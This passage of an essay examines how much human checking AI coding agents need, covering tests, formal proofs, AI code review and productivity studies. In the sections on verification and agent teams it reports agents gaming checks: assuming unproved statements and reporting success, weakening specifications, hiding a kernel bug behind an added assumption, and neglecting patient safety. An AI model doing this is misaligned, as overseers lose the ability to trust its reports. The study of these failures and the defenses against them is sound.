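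Agents' checks on their own work can still be useful. In Luu's later experience, agents that only had to explain when a bug was introduced were completely wrong about half the time. Requiring them to test their explanation by running the code eliminated most of the wrong answers. The fake video suggests that someone also has to check that the agent runs the real program.

Code can also pass its tests without solving the problem it was written for. In the simplest case, a program checks for the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. METR made this much harder in its 2025 study by keeping the tests hidden, but still had to exclude several attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

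Code can also fit its tests too closely without any cheating. Luu used agents to build a program that plays the board game Azul, and found it easy to make changes that let each new version beat all the earlier ones. This could look like a gain of 1,000 or 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, even though the program had become no better against people or against programs with a different style. New random inputs help when code has adapted to a fixed list of test cases, but they would not help here, because the test measured only how well the program played against its earlier versions.

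### A testing tool or more reasoning?

Teams can also let an agent test the finished product by using it as a person would. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) examined 90 runs in which agents built the same web application, a shared board for team discussions, from one detailed specification. A person scored every result on 14 criteria. In some runs, the agent could use a tool called Playwright to operate the application in a browser.

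With Claude Opus 4.7, the tool raised the median cost of a run by 42% at one level of reasoning effort and by 68% at a higher level, without improving how well the application worked. Most of the extra cost came from the model rereading a session filled with screenshots and tool output. The browser also couldn't reveal many of the failures. In 40 of the 90 runs, the application at first failed to build or run in a container, a standard package for deploying software, and an agent can't test the screens of an application that doesn't start.

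Raising the reasoning effort, which lets the model work through a problem for longer, helped much more:

| Claude Opus 4.7 | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the first try | 5 of 18 runs (28%) | 16 of 18 runs (89%) |
| Container worked on the first try | 13 of 18 runs | 17 of 18 runs |
| Corrective prompts from the evaluator, all runs | 16 | 3 |

The extra effort cut corrective prompts about fivefold and added 9% to 29% to the median cost. These figures exclude a later group of runs with an added paragraph asking for a polished visual design. At each effort level, only one in six of those runs was perfect. Including them lowers the success rate at extra-high effort to 17 of 24 runs, or 71%.

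Mehta's study covers one application and one evaluator, and it did not assign the settings at random. Newer models also seem to benefit from more reasoning. *CoworkerBench (2026)*, a test of agents as coworkers in an organization, found that raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the pass rate by 26.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 13.5 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Luu's small experiments gave mixed results. One model did steadily worse with more effort on one task and steadily better on another.

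A corrective prompt takes human time because someone has to describe the fault and try the application again. Fewer prompts therefore mean less work, but the evaluator still had to check all 14 criteria to learn that a run was perfect. A test that built and started the container could have done part of that checking. Mehta suggests such a test but points out that someone has to guess beforehand which kind of failure to look for.

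### A cost paid once and reused

Tests mostly turn checking into work that a team does once and then reuses. Suppose it takes 20 hours to build good tests for one part of a program, and they cut the human checking of each change from three hours to half an hour. After eight changes, the tests have saved as much time as they took to build. Over 100 changes, checking takes an average of 0.7 hours per change, including the time to build the tests. But if the team makes only one change, it spends 20.5 hours on checking that would have taken three hours without the tests.

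Nearly 2,000 agent sessions used Carlini's tests. *Can agentic coding raise the quality bar?* gives a smaller example, in which a programmer had to choose between three designs for storing data. The existing tests accessed the data only through its public commands, so they worked with any of the designs. Agents built all three, and the same tests checked each one. Based on measurements, the programmer then chose a different design from the one they had expected to choose.

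This counts against the version of reading (b) in which every feature needs the same three hours of checking as before. Automated tests save the most work on programs that change often while their rules stay the same. New behavior needs new rules, and people also have to sort out false alarms and judge whatever the rules leave out, such as whether the next person can understand the code. Even with its huge collection of old tests, Centaur employed about one test engineer for every designer.

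## How much of the checking can mathematical proof take over?

In formal verification, a person or an agent proves that a program satisfies a formal specification on every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. Specialists have done this for decades, but it took so long that few projects had time for it. Agents can now write most of the proofs, which leaves people to decide what to prove.

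### How formal verification works

The method has four parts:

- a formal specification, which states what the program must do in a notation with only one possible reading
- the program, along with a definition of what each of its instructions does
- a proof, which leads step by step from those definitions to the conclusion that every run of the program satisfies the specification
- a checker, a small program that confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic

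Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could decide, for every program, whether it meets its specification, so a person or an agent has to find the proof. Checking a finished proof is routine. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which are widely used for writing and checking proofs, reject any proof that contains a false step, so nobody needs to read the proof, even if an agent wrote it.

### Sorting a list of numbers

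Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. The obvious specification is that no number in the output is larger than the next one. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* gives an automated test that checks this rule on random lists. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, and proving that the program meets the specification would take only a line or two.

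A specification for sorting has to require that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as it did before. Together, these two rules leave only one right answer for each list. If the second rule required only that the output be as long as the input, a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0.

One way to sort is to take the numbers one at a time and insert each into a new list, just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The new list starts empty, so it is in order. Each insertion keeps it in order, because everything to the left of the inserted number is no larger and everything to the right is larger. Each step moves exactly one number, so none is lost or duplicated. This argument proves both rules for lists of any length.

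Even the corrected specification leaves things out. It sets no time limit, so a program that took a century to sort ten numbers would satisfy it. It also allows two customers called Smith to come out in either order when a list is sorted by surname, and somebody would have to decide whether that matters.

### seL4 before agents

The best-known verified program from before coding agents is seL4, an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of C. The proof and its supporting material have about 200,000 lines. According to slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research organization behind the project, the design took two person-years, and writing and debugging the first C version took less than three months. Verifying the kernel took 12 more person-years, and building the general verification tools took 10. Including the tools, the proof took about ten times as much work as the program, though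 the team expected a similar kernel to need only six person-years now that the tools existed.

Testing had found 16 bugs in this project. Verification found about 460, of which 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification, which was supposed to define correctness. When a proof fails, the program and the specification don't match, and a person has to work out which of them is wrong.

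Larger specifications took disproportionately more work. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites research on seL4 in which effort grew in proportion to proof length, and proof length grew with the square of the statement's length. Doubling the statement would quadruple the work, which is worse than the proportional growth in reading (c). *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) recommends building systems from small modules that people can verify separately. If the square rule held exactly, splitting one specification into ten equal, independent parts would cut the work by 90%.

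Changes also took a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification. Critics had argued as early as 1979 that a small change to a program can invalidate much of its proof.

### Security software in hours instead of weeks

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. An automatic prover breaks correctness into small statements, such as that a program never reads past the end of a particular list. It proved 49,280 of these statements, about a tenth of which were about a component that a person had written.

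AI agents wrote three modules and their proofs with about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in AI fees. Two protect keys against quantum computers, and the third handles SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. The supervisor spent about six hours on one of the encryption modules, FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about 240 hours for a comparable module and proof. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in human time, where the lower figure includes review and preparing instructions for the agents. The supervisor chose between designs that the agents proposed and compared the specifications with published standards, but wrote no code or proofs.

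The evidence for this saving comes from one comparison. For these three modules, the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors such as reading invalid memory. That does not show that the modules produce correct results, since a program that always returns zero would have no such errors either. The agents did prove that the results were correct for simpler components, including standard methods of encrypting data and computing digital fingerprints.

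### A kernel in 102 days

A more ambitious project aimed to verify the behavior of a whole operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, an MIT teaching system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. Claude Code agents wrote most of the proof, which runs to 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The main theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages in response.

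The xv6 project took 102 days from the first idea. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not record their hours, but even if both had worked every day, the total would be 204 person-days, or about one working year. The seL4 project spent 22 person-years on its proof and tools. The comparison is rough, because the two theorems differ and the xv6 project could build on decades of earlier research, including an existing formal model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also specialists, so other teams might need much longer.

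The surviving records contain 6,058 prompts totaling 160,000 words, or 24 words per line of the kernel. Many were as short as "finish the consoleintr proof". The long ones mostly settled which concepts the proof should use, because the agents were bad at choosing them. In the file system, for example, the agents tried to reason about individual bytes on the disk and could finish only after the researchers made them define files and directories first. Several times an agent produced more and more material for days without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame their own incomplete understanding of what they had asked for. They threw the work away and wrote a more precise request, and in three cases this took three attempts.

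Some of this effort was really planning. The researchers even had agents try to prove specifications they expected to fail, because the failed proofs showed which cases they had overlooked.

Small changes take much less work with agents. The researchers moved the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times, and the typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Most updates only moved code around in memory. The slowest took 12 hours, partly because it changed what the program was supposed to do. Strengthening a specification was the slowest part of the project, since one change could affect many other files.

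### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A checker can confirm that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone wants. In Philipp's SSH module, the agent combined the right inputs for an encryption key in the wrong order. The prover accepted the code because no specification covered the order. The connection appeared to work until OpenSSH, an independent program, could not read the first encrypted message.

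The FrodoKEM module had a similar fault. One step always used a setting that was right only for the smallest version of the method. The proof succeeded and the smallest version passed its official tests, but tests of the larger versions exposed the mistake. In both cases the team still needed an outside oracle, as GCC was for Carlini.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that a team working with the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and that Claude found bugs that had escaped notice for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The team took the small programs that developers already used for fuzzing and had Claude prove that these programs would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Nobody wrote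 a specification for any of the libraries, but people still audited Claude's changes to them.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example library that reads data in pieces to explain what this method can miss. If somebody requests more data than remains, the library should stop at the end, but it compares the request with the total length instead of the remaining length. With 64 bytes of data, a first request for 40 works, but a second request for 40 returns the remaining 24 followed by 16 bytes of whatever comes next in memory. The fuzzing program reads only once, so a proof that it never crashes is correct even though the library is unsafe.

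Lim and colleagues propose specifications that cover every permitted sequence of requests. They had agents draft these for 29 libraries from the code and documentation, then checked the drafts by hand. It is harder to prove that code meets such specifications, and the team has published them as a challenge for others.

### Modeling everything around the program

A proof also depends on a description of the world in which the program runs. In the password-reset example, someone could prove that no link changes a password more than once, assuming that the website handles one request at a time. That assumption can be false on a real site, where two requests may arrive almost together. The site could check the link for both requests before marking it as used, and then change the password twice even though the proof is valid.

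For xv6, this description had to cover the processor, memory, disk and power failures. The researchers wrote 77 tests to compare it with a real circuit board and two simulators, and found 35 differences. For example, their disk model carried out requests in the order they arrived, while one simulator could reorder them. They also found a mistake in the official model of the processor and 11 bugs in xv6 itself, including one in a search program that silently stopped reading at a very long line.

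People also have to trust the tools. Philipp's proofs are about source code, so an error in the compiler could still produce a faulty program. The xv6 and library proofs are about machine code, which removes that risk, but they still rely on the proof checker and the model of the machine.

An agent attacked a compression program that had been proved correct in Lean, and in 105 million fuzzing runs it found no memory faults in the program's own code (kirancodes.me). It did find two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover, one of them in the software that runs Lean programs (jmason.ie, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). Results like this suggest that people can stop checking the verified part for certain faults and spend their time checking where it meets unverified code.

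### When agents change the question

An agent that cannot prove a statement may weaken it or assume that it is true. One of Philipp's agents assumed several statements about an encryption module and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp's instructions now forbid this. The agent then began to exclude sections of code from the proof instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code has to be excluded for good reasons.

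Early in the xv6 project, agents often changed a function's specification to make its proof easier, sometimes so much that the specification guaranteed nothing useful. One agent ran into a kernel bug without recognizing it, altered the code and added an assumption that hid the problem. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) had agents prepare parts of two widely used programs, curl and libuv, for verification. The preparation exposed all three known bugs the researchers had chosen, but agents also tried to edit the developers' statements of what should be true.

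Some of the defenses are simple. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put specifications and proofs in separate files and told agents which files not to change. Rocq can also list every assumption behind a theorem. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) suggests putting bugs into the program and confirming that the proof then fails. In the sorting example, if the proof still goes through when the program is replaced with one that returns an empty list, the specification is too weak.

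A theorem can also accidentally prove nothing useful. Near the end of the xv6 project, the theorem about surviving a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it when they asked whether the work was finished.

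### Can agents write the specifications?

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes formal specifications for existing C code. On 50 programs, 97% of the statements it wrote were correct (precision), and they covered 89% of a complete specification (recall). Its specifications allowed a verifier to settle 604 of 811 questions about other programs, compared with 523 for the best earlier method. The system includes an agent that looks for weak statements, since a statement that guarantees almost nothing is easy to prove.

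But a specification inferred from code describes what the code does, which may not be what its owner wants. Given Alger's faulty password reset, such a system might correctly conclude that a link works any number of times until it expires, and somebody would have to read that and object. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarizes two 2026 meetings of researchers and engineers, where participants expected that judging whether specifications match what users want would become a central human skill.

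People don't have to judge every specification this way. The xv6 proof contains 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions, which the researchers reviewed only lightly. These are steps towards the main theorem, and if one is wrong in a way that matters, the main proof fails. The theorem about the console depends on only 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus the official processor model. A person who wants to know what the theorem means has to understand only those lines.

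### How long is the specification?

*The Specification Spectrum* objects that a complete formal specification of a messy, real-world application is often much longer and harder to write than the application. If so, asking people to read the specification instead of the code would give them more work. Whether the objection holds depends on the software.

| Software | What the specification contains | Length compared with the program |
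|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Two rules about the output | Far shorter |
| Compression | Decompressing restores the original | Far shorter |
| Translation into another language | The new program behaves like the old one | A tool can derive it |
| The xv6 kernel | 1,591 lines on behavior, 3,036 on the machine and disk | About 70% |
| The standard version of Python | A copy of the existing program | About as long |
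| A typical business application | Hundreds of separate decisions | Possibly longer |

The rule for compression is so short that it needs other requirements alongside it, because a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. For translation, Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that generates the specification from the original program, so people don't have to write one. The 70% for xv6 leaves out the official processor model, which adds another 21,000 lines, though other projects can reuse it.

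Python is at the other extreme because it has no precise written definition. In practice, Python is whatever its standard program, CPython, does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, therefore had agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The result already has 613,318 lines, including proofs, and covers 16% of the program. Anyone who read it to check CPython would save no time. The work still led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, draw the same distinction. AI-written proofs are very good at finding bugs, they argue, but a run without human direction does not establish that the code is correct. (Their company sells verification services.)

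Like tests, proofs cannot check some requirements, such as whether the screens of a messaging program that Philipp's agents built look acceptable. For ordinary applications, a team might prove only a few very important rules, such as that a transfer never creates money, and check the rest by other means.

Hickey proposes that where specifications are short, people stop reading code and review only changes to the specification. Hickey estimates that this would cut the attention spent on review by more than 90%. In an invented example, a reviewer reads 15 lines of specification instead of 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof. No one has yet measured how much human time this would save. A line of formal logic probably takes longer to understand than a line of code. At 300 lines an hour, the code would take 70 minutes to read. If each line of specification took ten times as long as a line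 of code, the 15 lines would take 30 minutes, a saving of 57% before counting the time somebody spent deciding what those lines should be.

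## Can other AI systems review the code instead of people?

Tests and proofs check code against stated rules. A reviewer can also notice faults that no rule covers, but reading code takes time, and many teams now give some of that work to an AI reviewer. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

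### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer starts from the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. It usually also gets the pull request's description, and often the whole codebase. It returns a list of findings. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), each finding gives a file and line numbers, the type of problem, its severity, a description and sometimes replacement code. For Alger's password reset, a good finding would point to the code that accepts the emailed link and explain that nothing marks the link as used.

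The agent produces these findings mostly by reading. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked ten models as they reviewed pull requests. Reading and searching files made up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%. The models might find more if they ran the code more often, since Luu found testing far more productive than reading.

After an AI reviewer reports a problem, the author of the change or the agent that wrote it has to correct the code or reject the finding. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags.

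Checking an AI reviewer's findings can use up the time it saves. The best reviewer that Yang, He and colleagues tested returned about six findings per pull request. If each took five minutes to check, a person would spend half an hour on them. The median pull request in the study changed 189 lines, which a person could read in 28 to 57 minutes at 200 to 400 lines an hour. A team that reads the code and checks every finding may catch more bugs, but it spends more time on review than before.

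### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

The same study introduced CRBugBench, a benchmark that includes 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed, but nobody told the agents there was a bug. An agent succeeded if it described the bug among its first five findings.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could catch security flaws. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 changes that had introduced or failed to remove flaws in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older or smaller models on 174 pull requests.

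| Benchmark | What the agents had to find | Best agent | Weakest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | Bugs in open-source projects | 71.9% | 33.0% |
| SecPRBench | Security flaws | 78.1% | 32.5% |
| CR-Bench | Defects in Python projects | about 33% | under 9% |

The best agents are improving quickly. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% about five months later. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

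Human reviewers had caught half of the CRBugBench bugs before the code was merged, and the other half had escaped them. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. People and the agent together would therefore have caught 82.1%, which is all of one half and 64.2% of the other. Without the people, the figure drops by about ten percentage points. (The even split reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how good human reviewers are.)

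Agents' bug detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private codebases. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with only 23% in the private ones. AI reviewers have trouble with bugs that require knowledge of the rest of the project to find.

Sensible comments are weak evidence of a thorough review. Pereira and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Code Assist detected only 8.1% of the known defects, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. In 68% of the misses on SecPRBench, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different problem.

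### False alarms

CRBugBench and SecPRBench don't measure how often agents report problems that aren't real. These false alarms were a serious weakness in 2025, when *SWR-Bench* found that some combinations of tool and model produced more than seven per pull request.

Newer models are more accurate, at least when they look for bugs in existing code. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents audit 20 whole codebases, then examined 100 findings from each of nine models. For six of the models, 89% to 95% of the findings with a clear verdict were real bugs. For the other three, only 64% to 73% were, so a person checking their findings would waste about a third of the effort.

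### Does the reviewer make the same mistakes as the author?

A reviewer helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the agent that wrote the code. Suppose the agent makes an error in 10% of its changes, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the reviewer catches this agent's errors as often as anyone else's, 2% of changes (0.10 × 0.20) get through with an error.

If the author and reviewer share blind spots, the reviewer tends to miss the errors the author makes. If this raises the miss rate to 60%, then 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of changes get through with an error, or 60 in 1,000 instead of 20. Current benchmarks can't show which figure is closer to the truth when agents review code written by agents. For example, the pull requests in CRBugBench date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of the bugs.

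Engineers faced the same problem long before AI with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. The method is extremely reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile.

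All 27 programs passed 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran each one on a million random inputs. Every program was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

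In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They collected 48 working programs in three programming languages, written with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs mistakenly calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification asked about the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller. Using different programming languages or models from different companies did not eliminate the shared failures.

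Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a trio could outvote. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two of their programs shared the circle mistake.

Studies outside programming also find correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, which is a reason to use another company's model for review. It also found more overlap between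 accurate models, so better models may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

SecPRBench provides the clearest evidence about review itself. Three of the leading models together found 238 of the 265 security flaws, and adding the other five found only four more. All eight missed the remaining 23. If their errors had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. Some of those flaws may be very hard to find, or the grading may have been too strict. Either way, adding a fourth or fifth AI reviewer would have helped a team very little.

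The author's explanation can also mislead a reviewer. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Running the code is a more independent check, as it was for Philipp's SSH module.

### Teams of agents that check less

Adding agents can even reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to either one Claude agent or a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

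With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about five for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's results on one task therefore did not predict its teams' behavior on the other.

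The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap and a smaller share of the gap on the news task.

Code review did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file.

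The two goals conflicted, so the experiment measured which one the agents favored, not how many ordinary bugs a team would miss. It also covered only Claude models. But the remedy takes hardly any human effort, since a person can put it in the agents' instructions once and reuse it.

### How AI review can save reading time

Agents can check one another's bug reports. Paina and colleagues had two models try to demonstrate each reported bug with a working example, and two other models decided the cases where the first two disagreed. A person graded 180 of the reports without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the models on 93% of those where both the person and the models reached a clear conclusion. A team could use a panel like this to discard most false alarms before anyone reads them. Shared blind spots matter less here, because a working example shows that the bug is real whichever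 model wrote it.

Simpler methods also help. Pereira and colleagues found that having an agent criticize and revise its own review raised the share of defects it found and the share of its comments that were useful, for every model they tested. Paina and colleagues ran one model ten times on the same code. Of the bugs it reported in every run, 10.5% matched something maintainers later fixed, compared with 7.0% of the bugs from a single run. But keeping only the repeated findings also discards real bugs.

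More thorough AI review can give people more to read. On SecPRBench, a specialized security tool from Anthropic raised detection by 7.7 percentage points, but it returned 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5 and cost about ten times as much.

Agents can also pick out the changes that people should review. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani says he has Claude Code or Codex sort batches of incoming pull requests to his open-source projects, and that this has changed how he spends his time. The chief executive of CodeRabbit, the AI review vendor that sponsored the LeadDev survey, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review, and that engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review lose the option to skip it until their record improves.

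Jellyfish, which sells analytics for engineering teams, compared 18 of its engineers in the two months before and after they began using an AI reviewer in June 2025. Pull requests per developer rose from 11.4 to 23.9, while reported bugs per developer fell from 2.7 to 2.2. The average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268. If these figures are right, each developer submitted 62% fewer lines in total, which left colleagues with much less to read. But Jellyfish had no control group and did not measure review hours. It also gives the same two sizes for a later comparison between users and non-users, so it is unclear which comparison they describe.

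### Real bugs that nobody fixes

Someone still has to decide what to do about a correct finding. Paina and colleagues compared the agents' findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over 18 months. Most of the findings were real bugs, but fewer than 9% matched one of those fixes. Agents reported more faulty arithmetic, for example, while maintainers more often added support for a kind of input that the program should have handled. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the real bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years.

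Some of those bugs may be important ones that the maintainers didn't know about or had no time to fix, while others may affect almost nobody. Sorting them requires knowing who uses the software and what those users need, so a long list of correct findings creates planning work.

The same is true when a reviewer has to judge whether a change is wanted at all. An AI reviewer can ask whether a password reset should log the user out on other devices, but it can't supply the answer. In the CRBugBench study, people also had about 2.7 times the odds that agents had of catching problems that make code harder to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs.

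Responsibility stays with people as well. LeadDev asked its survey respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Nearly half (48%) named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. Being accountable takes no time in itself, but it gives people a reason to check the change or find out how reliable the AI reviewer is. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track how many defects reach production, so most organizations may not know how many defects their AI reviewers miss.

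## What do studies of developers and firms show about total effort?

A team can hand much of its checking to tests and AI reviewers and still spend as long as before on each feature, if the time saved goes to prompts, repairs and waiting. Researchers have studied total effort in two ways. Some studies time people on whole tasks, which tests reading (a) directly but is hard to organize. Others count what developers or firms produce before and after adopting AI, which covers far more people but doesn't record their hours.

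### Timing whole tasks

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

In screen recordings of some of the work, the developers spent less time writing code and looking for information when they used AI, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output. They were also idle more often. Reviewing and correcting the output took about 9% of their time, so checking was only part of the added work.

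For these developers, AI took more time than it saved, a worse result than reading (a). But they were using early-2025 models, mostly in the code editor Cursor, and knew their projects so well that they could make many changes faster than they could explain them.

METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

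| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the saving, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

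Suppose nine tasks take two hours each with or without an agent, and a tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with an agent. Over all ten tasks, the agent saves 18 of 38 hours, or 47%. If the developer never submits the tenth task to the study, the study finds no saving.

It is harder to tell which way other problems might bias the results. Some participants worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running, and had trouble saying how long each task had taken. Some said the quality of their code, tests or documentation depended on whether they could use AI. Both trials also recorded only the time of the developer doing the task, so an extra hour of review by a colleague would not be counted.

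The second trial can't rule out reading (a), because both of its intervals include zero. The known biases mostly hide savings, so a real reduction is more likely than the intervals alone suggest. METR calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of any reduction. It has considered assigning fixed tasks, or having each participant use AI for everything or for nothing. It has since used a fixed task to compare two AI models, but every group in that experiment used AI.

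### From lines of code to releases

In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang combine public GitHub activity with records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers, covering 2022 to 2026.

The researchers matched each adopter with a developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2026 use AI privately and so can't serve as a clean comparison group. For example, a developer who started using an agent in the second week of March 2026 would be paired with one who was about as active in the same week of March 2025 and over the 12 weeks before it. The estimated effect is the difference in what the two did afterwards.

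This method removes seasonal patterns and most hidden AI use, but anything else that changed on GitHub within the year could be mistaken for an effect of AI. A developer might also adopt an agent because a big project is about to start. Demirer, Musolff and Yang checked that the matched developers had followed similar trends beforehand, and ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Autocomplete, an older tool that suggests code as the developer types, raised lines by 228% and releases by 10%. Adding agents that work unattended brought the combined increase in releases to about 30%.

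The economists attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They summarize this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, an elasticity of 1 would mean developers used about 10% more code per hour of effort. The economists estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which implies an increase of only about 2.5%. Extra code is therefore of little use unless people also do more of the work that follows it.

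The estimate fits reading (b), in which human work limits the gain, but it is based on output, not hours worked. The shrinking gains could also have other causes. Agents may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and a project with monthly releases may put more into each one instead of releasing more often. Developers on GitHub also include volunteers, who can program for longer if they enjoy a new tool. If their hours rose by 20%, the time per release would not have fallen.

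### Coding and review at 655 firms

Employees' working time is less flexible, and firms keep records of finished work. For *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, the analytics company whose comparison of its own engineers appears above. Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopter with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all.

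Chen and Stratton measured finished work by the number of issues resolved in Jira, which many companies use to track tasks. A firm resolves an issue when the code is in use, so an abandoned pull request does not count. They also estimated how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average, which suggests that firms weren't just splitting or enlarging their tasks.

The results changed as the data grew. The August 2026 version covered work up to March, and the November version added five months and included 720,542 engineers. Woodruff (2026) gives the November figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

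| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

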